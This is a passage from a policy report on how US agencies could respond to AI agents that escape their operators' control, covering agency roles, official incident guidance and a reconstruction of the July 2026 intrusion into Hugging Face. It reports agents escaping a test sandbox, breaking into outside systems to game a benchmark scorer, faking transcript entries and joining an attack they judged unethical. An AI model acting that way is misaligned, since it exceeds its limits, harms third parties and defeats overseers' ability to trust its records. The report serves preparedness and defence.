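The cyber system is least suited to an agent that never breaks into anything. Such an agent might do legitimate freelance work, buy computing power with the proceeds and keep running after its operator had lost control of it. No computer would be in danger, so there might be no cyber incident under the directive, and neither the FBI nor CISA would have an obvious reason to act until the agent did harm. The agencies know about this mismatch. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) distinguishes incidents in which an agent escapes its operator's controls from cybersecurity incidents, and gives unauthorised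 financial transactions as an example of an escape that need not be a cybersecurity incident.

### What the other agencies could add

| Body | What it could contribute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sector agencies, such as Treasury for finance and Energy for power | Contacts with operators, knowledge of what an outage would do, and a seat in the coordination group when an incident affects their sector | An agent can spread through many sectors at once |
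| FEMA, the disaster agency | Coordination of relief if the incident causes physical damage, such as a loss of power or water | No part in finding or removing the agent |
| NSA | Intelligence on foreign networks and technical analysis | Legal restrictions on what it does inside the United States |
| CAISI | Knowledge of open-weight models it has tested | No investigative or enforcement powers, and no assigned role under Directive 41 |
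| White House | Settling disputes between agencies and choosing priorities | Few technical responders of its own |

The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the armed forces, including Cyber Command, from enforcing the law at home unless Congress or the Constitution authorises it, and surveillance law restricts what the NSA can collect on people in the United States. But the Pentagon manages the response on its own networks, and the intelligence director does the same for the intelligence agencies. An agent that reached a civilian department, a military base and a private hospital would therefore face three sets of responders with different powers.

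DHS would probably be the busiest sector agency. The annex makes it responsible for ten sectors, including information technology and communications, which cover most hosting providers.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sits on the Cyber Response Group. Commerce and one other member could request a coordination group, which CAISI could then join, but someone would have to think of this during the incident. The October guidance uses CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI), though most people still call it CAISI.

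On October 4, 2026, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which might look like the missing lead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) describes its job as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups.

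That is well short of running an emergency response. Trump did not explain at the launch what powers the force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). None of the four named members comes from the FBI, DHS or the Commerce Department. A month later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the force, and experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that without the agency, the force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. Those operators could be among an agent's victims, and CISA already has the job of helping them.

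Clayton's two positions could also cause confusion. In a significant cyber incident, the intelligence director's office supports the other agencies, but Clayton might expect to direct them as head of the task force, or they might wait for instructions. There is no public rule for which role would come first.

### Capacity

The government's response to AI-assisted hacking in late 2026 followed the usual division of roles, much as Directive 41 intends. CISA addressed network defenders, while the FBI asked for reports. On November 30, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", software packages such as Artex and Cairn that use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. The next day, the FBI's director promoted Countershift, a six-step approach meant to help organisations prepare for intrusions and report them faster. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*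 (Zurier, 2026) describes both.

By then CISA was already responding to "numerous" incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also described a wider run of cyber incidents, not all of them necessarily involving AI, at the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Agriculture and Justice, the last of which leads threat response.

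CISA also has fewer people for this work, having lost about a third of its workforce during 2025. Caseload and headcount are crude measures of capacity, since a large outbreak would take priority over routine work. The annex to Directive 41 requires each regular member of the Cyber Response Group to have procedures for bringing in dedicated leaders, staff and facilities when an incident exceeds its normal capacity. But these procedures mostly reassign people from other tasks, so they would help less when many departments were already cleaning up their own networks, as could easily happen with an agent that spreads by itself.

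### Does the government need a named AI lead?

There is a good practical argument that the cyber system is enough. When the first report comes in, nobody knows whether the intruder is a person, a conventional worm or an agent. Cyber responders have to make the first inquiries, and a separate AI agency would either wait for their findings or duplicate their work. An agent also relies on the same weaknesses as any other intruder. Zurier reports that CISA believes agentic attack tools mainly add speed and scale, and don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) likewise argue that well-established cybersecurity and policy measures can largely control the risks from AI.

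Robert Saul, who runs the team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers with security incidents, made a similar case at a NIST workshop in May 2026. In his abstract, printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Saul calls responding to AI incidents "not a new discipline" and describes it as the familiar planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. His argument is persuasive for a company whose own AI system goes wrong, but neither it nor CISA's observation is much evidence about an agent that no one controls. The decisions Saul discusses, such as whether to kill an agent in the middle of a task or return to an earlier version of its model, are made by whoever controls the agent, and CISA's observation comes from attacks with people behind them.

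On the other side, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, treat loss of control as a separate class of emergency and argue that it needs comprehensive response protocols. At the NIST workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the AI security firm Zenity took a position between the two. He thinks the usual stages of incident response still apply but that agents expose a weakness in each one. For example, responders can't contain an agent just by isolating part of a network, because its reach depends on which accounts and tools it has permission to use. Investigations also fail if nobody captured the right records beforehand, and there may be no such records for an open-weight agent whose operator is missing. Fixing these weaknesses requires better methods and more technical staff, and naming a lead agency would not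 by itself supply either.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) makes the most concrete proposal for a single lead agency. AI providers would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that agency could then coordinate emergency containment and demand information to establish the cause. This would work well for a closed model, but an agent running on downloaded weights may have no provider to notice or report the incident. The agency would then learn of it from victims, as the FBI and CISA already do.

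A stronger reason to name a lead agency is that the FBI and CISA can disagree about how soon to shut down an infected server. The FBI may prefer to leave it running for a few hours, because watching the agent could reveal its operator or the location of other copies. CISA and the server's owner will usually want it shut down at once. Directive 41 requires responders to balance investigation against recovery, but it provides no way to settle a disagreement between the two agencies short of taking it to the White House. A day's delay may be tolerable in a conventional espionage case, but an agent like Palisade's can copy itself within an hour.

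There therefore seems to be little reason to create a new agency, but a fairly strong one to decide in advance who has the final word. The president could do this by amending Directive 41. The amendment might make the FBI the default lead for agents with no known operator, give CAISI a fixed seat in the coordination group, and cover agents that have escaped control without breaking into a computer. The lead agency would have no more power over privately owned machines than the FBI has today, but it could make decisions faster within existing law.

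Agencies could test how much those faster decisions would help before reorganising anything. The annex already requires them to practise the directive's procedures in exercises. An exercise involving an agent with no developer, no known operator and victims in a dozen states would show fairly quickly whether the FBI and CISA can agree on when to shut it down.

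## How far do current response plans assume a cooperative developer?

Most steps in current plans depend on the operator, the organisation running the agent, and fewer need the company that trained the model. When a closed model runs on its maker's servers, these are often the same company, so the plans can look more dependent on AI laboratories than they are. A business that runs a downloaded model can follow most of the official advice without help from whoever published the weights. If the operator is missing, nobody can carry out most of that advice, and responders have to fall back on ordinary network defence.

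### The ten practices of October 2026

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published one document with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents, though press coverage made it look like two. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which companies test models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported ten practices for responding to incidents. The passages Johnson quotes come from the same document, and the sandbox controls are part of its first practice.

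The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. According to Johnson, many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. The agencies therefore wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They said the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, and the NSA (2026), in its announcement, encouraged every organisation that uses advanced AI to adopt them.

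The practices cover what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes actions that the operator ordered and actions that an attacker caused, for instance by hiding instructions in text the agent reads or by planting a backdoor in the model. It therefore excludes outbreaks in which an operator told the agent to spread, which the experiments so far suggest are the more likely kind.

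The definition excludes attacks that someone ordered because those are ordinary cyber incidents, which other guidance covers. But the definition is hard to apply when the operator is missing. Responders can't tell whether an agent acted without instructions unless they have seen its instructions, so they would have to choose between the two sets of guidance before they had the evidence.

The preparation steps require the operator's cooperation but not the developer's. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, running it on single-use infrastructure, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway and building a way to shut it down quickly. They also recommend drills, a severity scoring system and outside auditors. A hospital that ran GLM-5.3 on rented servers could do all of this without help from Z.ai, the model's developer.

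The agencies tell companies to watch for channels through which an agent could copy the model's weights or run inference unmonitored. With a closed model, this technical control keeps an escaped agent dependent on the developer's servers. It loses most of its value with an open-weight model, because the agent can download the weights from a public site even if the operator guards its own copy.

The next steps are to monitor the agent, collect evidence and shut down unwanted activity. The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI systems for this because they had too much data for people to review. Anyone running an open model faces the same choice on a smaller scale. But if the operator has disappeared, responders have only the scattered records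 of hosting providers and victims, and each host has to shut down the agent separately.

The recovery step is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. After an outbreak that nobody controls, no one will want to restart the agent. Responders will instead have to establish that no copies survive, which is much harder.

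The reporting steps may suffer most from the lack of a developer. A laboratory can use its logs to see which outside systems its agent touched and warn their owners, some of whom won't have noticed anything. The agencies also recommend a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents to the company. The victim of an unidentified agent doesn't know which company to contact, or whether there is one. It can complain to the hosting provider whose address the attack came from, or go to the FBI, but neither has a complete record of what the agent did. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, already considers victims dangerously exposed under the October practices, and victims of an agent with no developer would be worse off.

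### Advice for organisations that run agents

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, wrote it with CISA, the NSA and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Its advice on design is mainly for developers, its advice on building and testing is for developers and vendors, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators.

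"Developer" here means whoever builds the agent, which is broader than its meaning in most discussions of AI policy. The developer could be a small firm that connects a downloaded model to its own software. Without any involvement from the publisher of the weights, such a firm can give each agent its own identity and keys, prevent agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs that record their actions, and make them stop and ask a person when they are uncertain.

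Open weights even make one recommended measure easier. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations be able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. An operator with the weights on its own disk can always do this, while a closed model's customer depends on the developer to keep offering the old version. The training advice is harder to follow. It includes exposing agents to simulated attacks and designing rewards that discourage them from exploiting loopholes, which takes specialist skill and, for the largest models, more hardware than most operators have.

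The six agencies also use the term "rogue agents", but for compromised agents within a group of cooperating agents. Such an agent can mislead the others, alter logs and spread malicious plans. The group still belongs to an organisation that can disconnect it, so the agencies don't mean an agent nobody can stop.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for the US intelligence agencies, has promoted a simpler measure, which is to write a short-term containment plan for every AI system before anyone deploys it. Brennen (2026) recommends this in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* because it can take weeks to understand why a system failed, and staff need to know what to do with it in the meantime. This suits open-weight models well, because staff can follow the plan without understanding the model. Brennen also thinks an organisation's policy should cover when to keep watching a system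 and when to intervene, the same choice that could divide the FBI and CISA.

All of this advice works only if the operator wants to follow it. The operator of the MJ Rathbun agent had followed some of it by using an isolated machine and separate accounts. These precautions limited the risk to the operator but did not protect the maintainer whom the agent attacked.

### Plans that depend on information from laboratories

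CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) is a guide to voluntarily sharing information about security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. CISA wrote it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, for companies that provide, develop or adopt AI. An organisation that discovers a problem sends CISA the technical details, and CISA can then warn others.

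This route is still available when there is no developer, but CISA will learn less through it. Suppose the small engineering firm from the earlier example reports a language model that it never installed. The firm can describe the files and the network traffic, but it can't tell CISA how the model was trained or whether the behaviour has occurred before. If the firm doesn't use AI in its own work, the playbook is not obviously meant for it, and it would probably report the incident as an ordinary intrusion.

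The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that the standards, methods and portable equipment of incident response teams covered AI. It also called for changes to CISA's response playbooks for federal agencies, so that an agency's chief information security officer would consult its chief AI officer and CAISI, among others. Consulting CAISI could help even if no developer cooperates, because CAISI can download and test an open-weight model. But the duty to consult would apply only to federal agencies, and the plan leaves the procedures for others to write.

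RAND's 2025 report on loss-of-control emergencies relies on developers more heavily than any of these plans. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures, and establish and practise procedures for escalating an incident. Their recommendations for governments cover matters such as mandatory reporting, whistleblower protection, international coordination and the security of model weights. They don't give anyone else the job of preparing containment measures if the developer can't.

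The authors recognise part of this problem. They note that detection currently relies on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with limited checking by outsiders. They add that open-source models make detection harder because people can use and modify them with little oversight. Their key takeaways do not extend this point to containment, although it applies there just as strongly.

Some of RAND's recommendations would still help without a cooperative developer. Tracking computing resources could reveal an agent that needs data-centre hardware, whoever runs it, but protecting weights has no value once they are public. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, which would slow responders whether or not a developer was helping them.

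### Containment that needs no developer

The official guidance that depends least on developers is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the November 30 alert about attack tools built on AI agents. CISA urges organisations under attack to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security updates promptly, require logins that resist phishing and divide their networks so that an intruder can't move freely. None of these steps requires knowing which model the attacker is using.

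The advice on detection also fits an agent that can rewrite its own code. CISA tells defenders to send their logs to a separate, protected system and to look for bursts of activity and disabled security tools. Storing logs separately is consistent with the Toronto worm researchers' conclusion that investigators can't trust records on a machine the agent controls. Defenders should also check for unusual outgoing traffic, which could reveal an infected machine that sends requests to a model running elsewhere.

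Advance authorisation is the most useful step against an agent that copies itself. In reporting the alert, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) highlights CISA's recommendation that organisations name the people who may take containment actions during an incident, and approve and test those actions beforehand. A technician on night duty could then disconnect a server without waking a manager. If the technician had to spend an hour looking for permission, an agent that copies itself as quickly as Palisade's did could spread to another machine in that time.

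"Advance authorisation" here means only that an organisation has given its own staff permission to act on its own systems. It doesn't let CISA or the FBI disconnect anyone's server, and it can't help a business that has never heard of the alert or a household whose television box is infected. The alert deals with people using AI tools, so CISA had no need to consider attacks that continue after the operator has lost control. Whether the operator still has control makes little difference to the owner of a targeted network in the first few hours.

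### The plans step by step

The table sets out the main steps in each plan and what would happen if the party meant to take them were missing.

| Plan | Step | Party assumed | If that party is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA, ten practices | Limit the agent's access and build a way to terminate it | Organisation running the agent | Potential victims can restrict only their own networks |
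| Same | Block channels for copying the weights | Organisation running the agent, with secret weights | The agent can download the weights elsewhere |
| Same | Monitor the agent and keep evidence | Organisation running the agent | Investigators piece together records from hosts and victims |
| Same | Shut down unwanted activity | Organisation running the agent | Each host or machine owner has to stop its own copies |
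| Same | Strengthen containment before restarting | Organisation running the agent | Nobody restarts it; responders have to search for surviving copies |
| Same | Warn affected parties and notify the government | Organisation running the agent | Victims have to notice the harm and report it themselves |
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Return the agent to an earlier version | Operator or vendor | Hosts can stop the agent but not correct it |
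| Brennen | Follow a short-term containment plan | Organisation that deployed the system | No plan exists for that agent |
| CISA's 2025 playbook | Share technical details of an incident | AI provider, developer or adopter | Victims can report, but know little about the model |
| AI Action Plan | Consult CAISI and chief AI officers | Federal agency under attack | Other victims have no equivalent duty or right |
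| Somani and colleagues | Detect loss of control through testing and monitoring | Developer | Old test results may help; nobody monitors the copies |
| Same | Escalate the incident | Developer, with government reporting rules | Reports from victims have to trigger the response |
| Same | Contain the system quickly | Developer | Hosts and machine owners have to do it, without a plan |
| CISA, November alert | Patch, divide networks and protect logs | Owner of the threatened network | That network stays exposed; others can still protect theirs |
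| Same | Take preapproved containment actions | Owner's authorised staff | The infected machine keeps running |

The steps in CISA's alert apply unchanged when no developer controls the agent, because the owner of a threatened machine can take them alone. The same is true of a few measures in the guidance from ASD's ACSC, such as refusing access to any agent that isn't on a trusted register. A company could use such a register to turn away an unknown agent that requests access openly, but the register would not stop one that breaks in.

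Most of the October practices and nearly all the advice on running agents work for an open model only while its operator is known and willing to cooperate. A smaller group of steps fails even with a cooperative operator, mainly those that depend on secret weights, on a laboratory's ability to observe many customers at once, or on knowledge of how the model was trained.

### Is it reasonable to plan around developers?

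Planning around developers made good sense in 2026. The most capable models are closed, so new kinds of dangerous behaviour will probably appear first inside a laboratory. The year's best-known escapes came mostly from large companies that officials could easily contact. Their staff read government guidance and have strong reasons to follow it, whereas a hostile operator would ignore even well-written voluntary advice.

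Older evidence also supports planning for accidents at responsible organisations. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which involved no attacker. In cases like these, somebody usually owns the system and wants it fixed. But the incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before agents could break into computers, so the figure is a poor guide to incidents now.

The incidents of 2026 are more relevant, but the public record probably overstates the share that came from laboratories. A large company has logs that may reveal a model's escape, staff to investigate it and some pressure to disclose it. If an open-weight agent escapes from a rented server, the only sign may be a victim's report of a hacking attempt. The known cases show that closed models escape from well-funded companies, but they are weak evidence of how often open-weight models escape from other operators.

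Much agent activity already takes place outside the laboratories. The attacks on government agencies and infrastructure that Greig reported in December used agent tools that any attacker could run, and CISA's alert does not identify the models involved. People directed those attacks, so they were not the work of rogue agents in the sense used here. But those people had no intention of helping responders, who therefore faced a similar practical problem.

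Timing is another reason not to plan only around developers. Open-weight models catch up with the hacking ability of closed ones within months, while official response plans can take years to update. If the government starts planning only after an open model has a dangerous ability, the plan will come too late.

Responders can use a company's help even if their plan doesn't depend on it. If a company turns out to be serving the model, it can cut the agent off within minutes, which makes the rest of the response easier. But a plan that starts with a call to the developer may stall if there is nobody to call. It therefore seems sensible for responders to ask at once whether any company is running the model, while hosts and victims begin containment without waiting for the answer.

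The agencies could adapt the October practices fairly easily. They could say that responders should take the same first steps whether or not anyone instructed the agent, and leave blame for later. They could also decide who collects reports, links them and warns the likely next victims when there is no developer to do so. CISA is the natural choice because it already helps victims of cyberattacks, although it is short of staff. This would require no new legal powers, but CISA would need people who can recognise the same agent in reports that look unrelated.

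## Who can work out what the agent is and how it behaves?

Responders can learn a good deal about an agent without its developer's help, and open-weight agents are in some ways easier to study than others. Finding people who can start within days is harder. The best evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and its staff spent a week without knowing what had attacked them. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, so they had a controlling developer, but until OpenAI realised this, Hugging Face was in much the same position as the victim of an agent without one.

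### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 8, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, escaped OpenAI's closed test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI traced the escape to a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied the agents with software packages. The agents then took over an outside machine. A customer of the cloud firm Modal had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's technology chief said the agents had not broken into Modal's platform, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

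Over the weekend of July 11 and 12, the agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and run commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one server process to having administrator access on several clusters of machines. Hugging Face's detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several warning signs and exposed the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. While doing this, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine hosted at Modal. The last agent action they could recover dates from July 13.

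Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading American models, through their makers' commercial services. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safety filters blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the days they would have expected.

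Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* on July 16, 2026. By then it had told law enforcement about the incident, but it still could not say whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or a closed model with its safeguards bypassed.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity inside its research systems. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its evidence also contained the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned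 it was responsible by asking the victim to cancel stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was responsible on July 21.

The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials, account names and server names. Nobody recognised the model from its behaviour. Similar traces could lead investigators to the operator of an open-weight agent, but there might be no second company with matching records.

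### What OpenAI's records added

| Question | What Hugging Face knew by July 16 | What OpenAI's records later showed |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work |
| How many agents? | An agent system acting through many short-lived sandboxes | About 700, out of about 1,200 sharing a message board |
| How did it get in? | Two flaws in the processing of datasets | The earlier escape from OpenAI's test environment as well |
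| What did it want? | Not established publicly | To cheat on ExploitGym |
| Who else was affected? | A machine used as a base for the attack | Four accounts on four outside services |
| Could anyone stop every copy? | Hugging Face could act only on its own systems | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, shut down the research model and locked away its weights |

Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems without knowing any of the answers in the last column, which is encouraging for responders who must work without a developer's help. But the attack was already fading. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents' test runs, including those of every central coordinator they identified, had ended by the morning of July 12. An agent with its own computing power might have kept going.

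An agent's commands alone can mislead investigators about its motive. Hugging Face concluded in its technical timeline that the intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, read the agents' reasoning and reached a slightly different view. They concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by the wrong method. The difference matters to a defender trying to predict what an agent will attack next.

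IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) recounts that, after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched the logs of 141,006 of its own test runs for unnoticed victims and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Nobody could run such a search for an agent whose copies sit on unrelated machines. Authorities could also send demands to the developer, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records.

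Even with a developer, however, help was slow. On June 27, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning of its research network to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed the later attack only after someone had notified the FBI. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, thought that some companies might not have been as open about the attack.

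Responders to the next such attack could save time by asking the main AI companies on the first day to search their logs for a list of distinctive credentials and server names. A match would identify the developer. If every company found nothing, an open-weight model would be only somewhat more likely, because OpenAI would probably have reported finding nothing on July 17.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

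Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing who had attacked it, but a government facing a deadly attack might find it much harder to act without that knowledge. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports how participants handled this problem in Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise. The exercise was run four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. They acted as a committee of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions, and advised the president on how to respond. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

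Each two-hour exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government did not know who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

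Attribution dominated the discussion because the right response depended on who was responsible. If China was behind the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

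Players wanted a team that could rapidly analyse an unfamiliar model, help trace its origin or owner, judge whether the attack was deliberate and develop countermeasures. They disagreed about what form it should take. Many pointed out that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, so the government might need a partnership with AI laboratories. The government would also need information from the owners of affected networks. Players also wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and they thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

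The exercise is good evidence of what information decision-makers would ask for, but weak evidence of whether analysts could provide it, because the organisers told the players the answer in the second turn. They also chose an extreme scenario, with agents far more capable than any in the replication experiments. Still, the week's delay was plausible. At Hugging Face, seven days passed between the last recorded action and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and luck played a large part in ending the delay.

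### Identifying the base model

The model is easiest to identify when investigators have seized a machine that holds its weights. They can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the hashes of published files. A match identifies an unaltered model within minutes. A compressed or fine-tuned copy will not match, but investigators can still read the number and size of its layers and its vocabulary from the files. These details often narrow the search to one family of models. Comparing the weights with those of models in that family may then show which one the copy was made from, if whoever modified it has not disguised its origin.

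Many infected machines will hold no weights because their copies of the agent rely on a model running elsewhere, as most copies did in the Toronto worm experiment. Investigators would have to find the address that these copies were contacting, and the requests may include the model's name. If investigators can't reach the machine that runs the model, they can only compare the agent's output with that of known models, which is much weaker evidence. Asking the agent which model it uses won't give a reliable answer, because models sometimes misidentify themselves.

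Identifying the model does not identify the attacker, because anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. At Hugging Face, the defenders were the ones using it. Schneier suggests that the intrusion would have caused an international crisis if the model behind it had come from a Chinese company. That reaction could be a serious mistake if the model were open-weight. Officials who hear in the first hours that the model is Chinese might respond as they would to a Chinese attack, when the operator could just as easily be in the United States.

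### Recovering instructions and memory

An agent's instructions are text, and investigators can often recover them. Programs such as OpenClaw keep their memory and standing rules in ordinary files. Other software may hold the latest instructions only in the computer's working memory, whose contents disappear when the machine shuts down, so it is usually better to disconnect the machine from the network, then copy its memory before turning it off. If the agent is on a rented virtual machine, the hosting provider may be able to copy the memory and disk from outside, where the agent cannot interfere.

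Encryption makes an agent's actions harder to reconstruct, but not always impossible. OpenAI's agents had split many of their commands into pieces and encrypted them, yet Hugging Face deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions and checked them against its platform's logs.

An open-weight agent may leave more evidence than OpenAI's agents did. Hugging Face recovered commands and results, but the reasoning behind them was in OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's chief executive later asked OpenAI to release redacted versions of those records, according to Fortune (2026). If investigators seize a machine on which an agent runs its own model, they may find the weights, the instructions and, depending on how the operator set up the software, a full record of the reasoning.

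Investigators can't assume such records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had faked some entries by making one command look like another. The fakes were small and apparently meant to fool the test's scorer, not human investigators, but the same trick would mislead an investigator who relied on the transcript alone. Hosting providers' network records are a useful check because the agent normally can't alter them.

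### Running the same model in a laboratory

Once investigators know the model and have at least some of its instructions, they can run another copy and see what it does. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, have shown that this can work even for outsiders. The team, from Texas A&M University, used AI agents to rebuild publicly reported incidents offline. For each one they built two versions, identical except for the feature that the report blamed for the harm. They then ran current models repeatedly in both and calculated

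effect of the feature = P(harm with the feature) − P(harm without it).

In one incident, an OpenAI agent entered restricted parts of an Australian Medicare portal. The team rebuilt the incident to test the suspected cause, a saved sign-in that the agent found in the browser. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions when the sign-in gave them access, and in none of 30 comparison sessions, which strongly supports the suspected cause. The team reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 such reconstructions, which cost about $3.28 each to build.

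Responders could use the same method on a runaway agent. Suppose investigators recover an instruction to keep a service available and suspect that it causes the agent to copy itself. They could run the model with and without that instruction and count the copies. They could also test which error messages or lost connections make the model give up, before trying them on the live agent.

Published weights make an agent easier to study because investigators can run as many copies of the model as they like, and no provider can block the work or withdraw the model. Outsiders studying OpenAI's unreleased research model depended on the company, which could have refused them access. The METR and Redwood researchers worked at OpenAI for six days in total and received more than a thousand transcripts, under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information. They reported that OpenAI removed nothing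 else important to their conclusions.

Investigators can learn less from a laboratory copy if someone has altered the model. If they have recovered the altered weights, they can test those directly, though they could still miss a hidden trigger. If they know only which public model it came from, they can use the original to predict the agent's abilities more reliably than its choices. A sensible team would test both the original and a version with its refusals removed, and rely mainly on findings that hold for both.

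Too few test runs can also make an agent look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues calculate that a model that causes no harm in 30 sessions could still cause harm in up to about 11% of sessions. At that rate, an agent with thousands of copies would cause harm many times a day.

Investigators who test a single copy may also miss behaviour that appears only in groups. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in to help the other agents, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. An investigator who tested one of them alone would probably not have predicted this.

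The laboratory has to be secure, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment designed to hold them. IST found three conditions common to the summer's incidents: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet. A team studying a rogue agent would have to accept the first condition, but it should monitor the agent in real time. It should also load all the software it needs in advance and use machines with no outside connection.

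### Who could do this work?

CAISI is the natural place in government to start, because it may already have a record of the original model's behavior from earlier tests. But examining a seized server takes different skills from testing a model. The FBI has digital forensic specialists and can seize machines with a warrant, so the two would need to work as one team.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have large computers and secure facilities, which would help in studying a model as big as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The NSA has long experience reverse-engineering foreign malware, and it may know whether a foreign government is involved. There is little public evidence of how quickly either could begin. Published accounts of the Hugging Face case mostly credit private companies and researchers with the technical work, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini.

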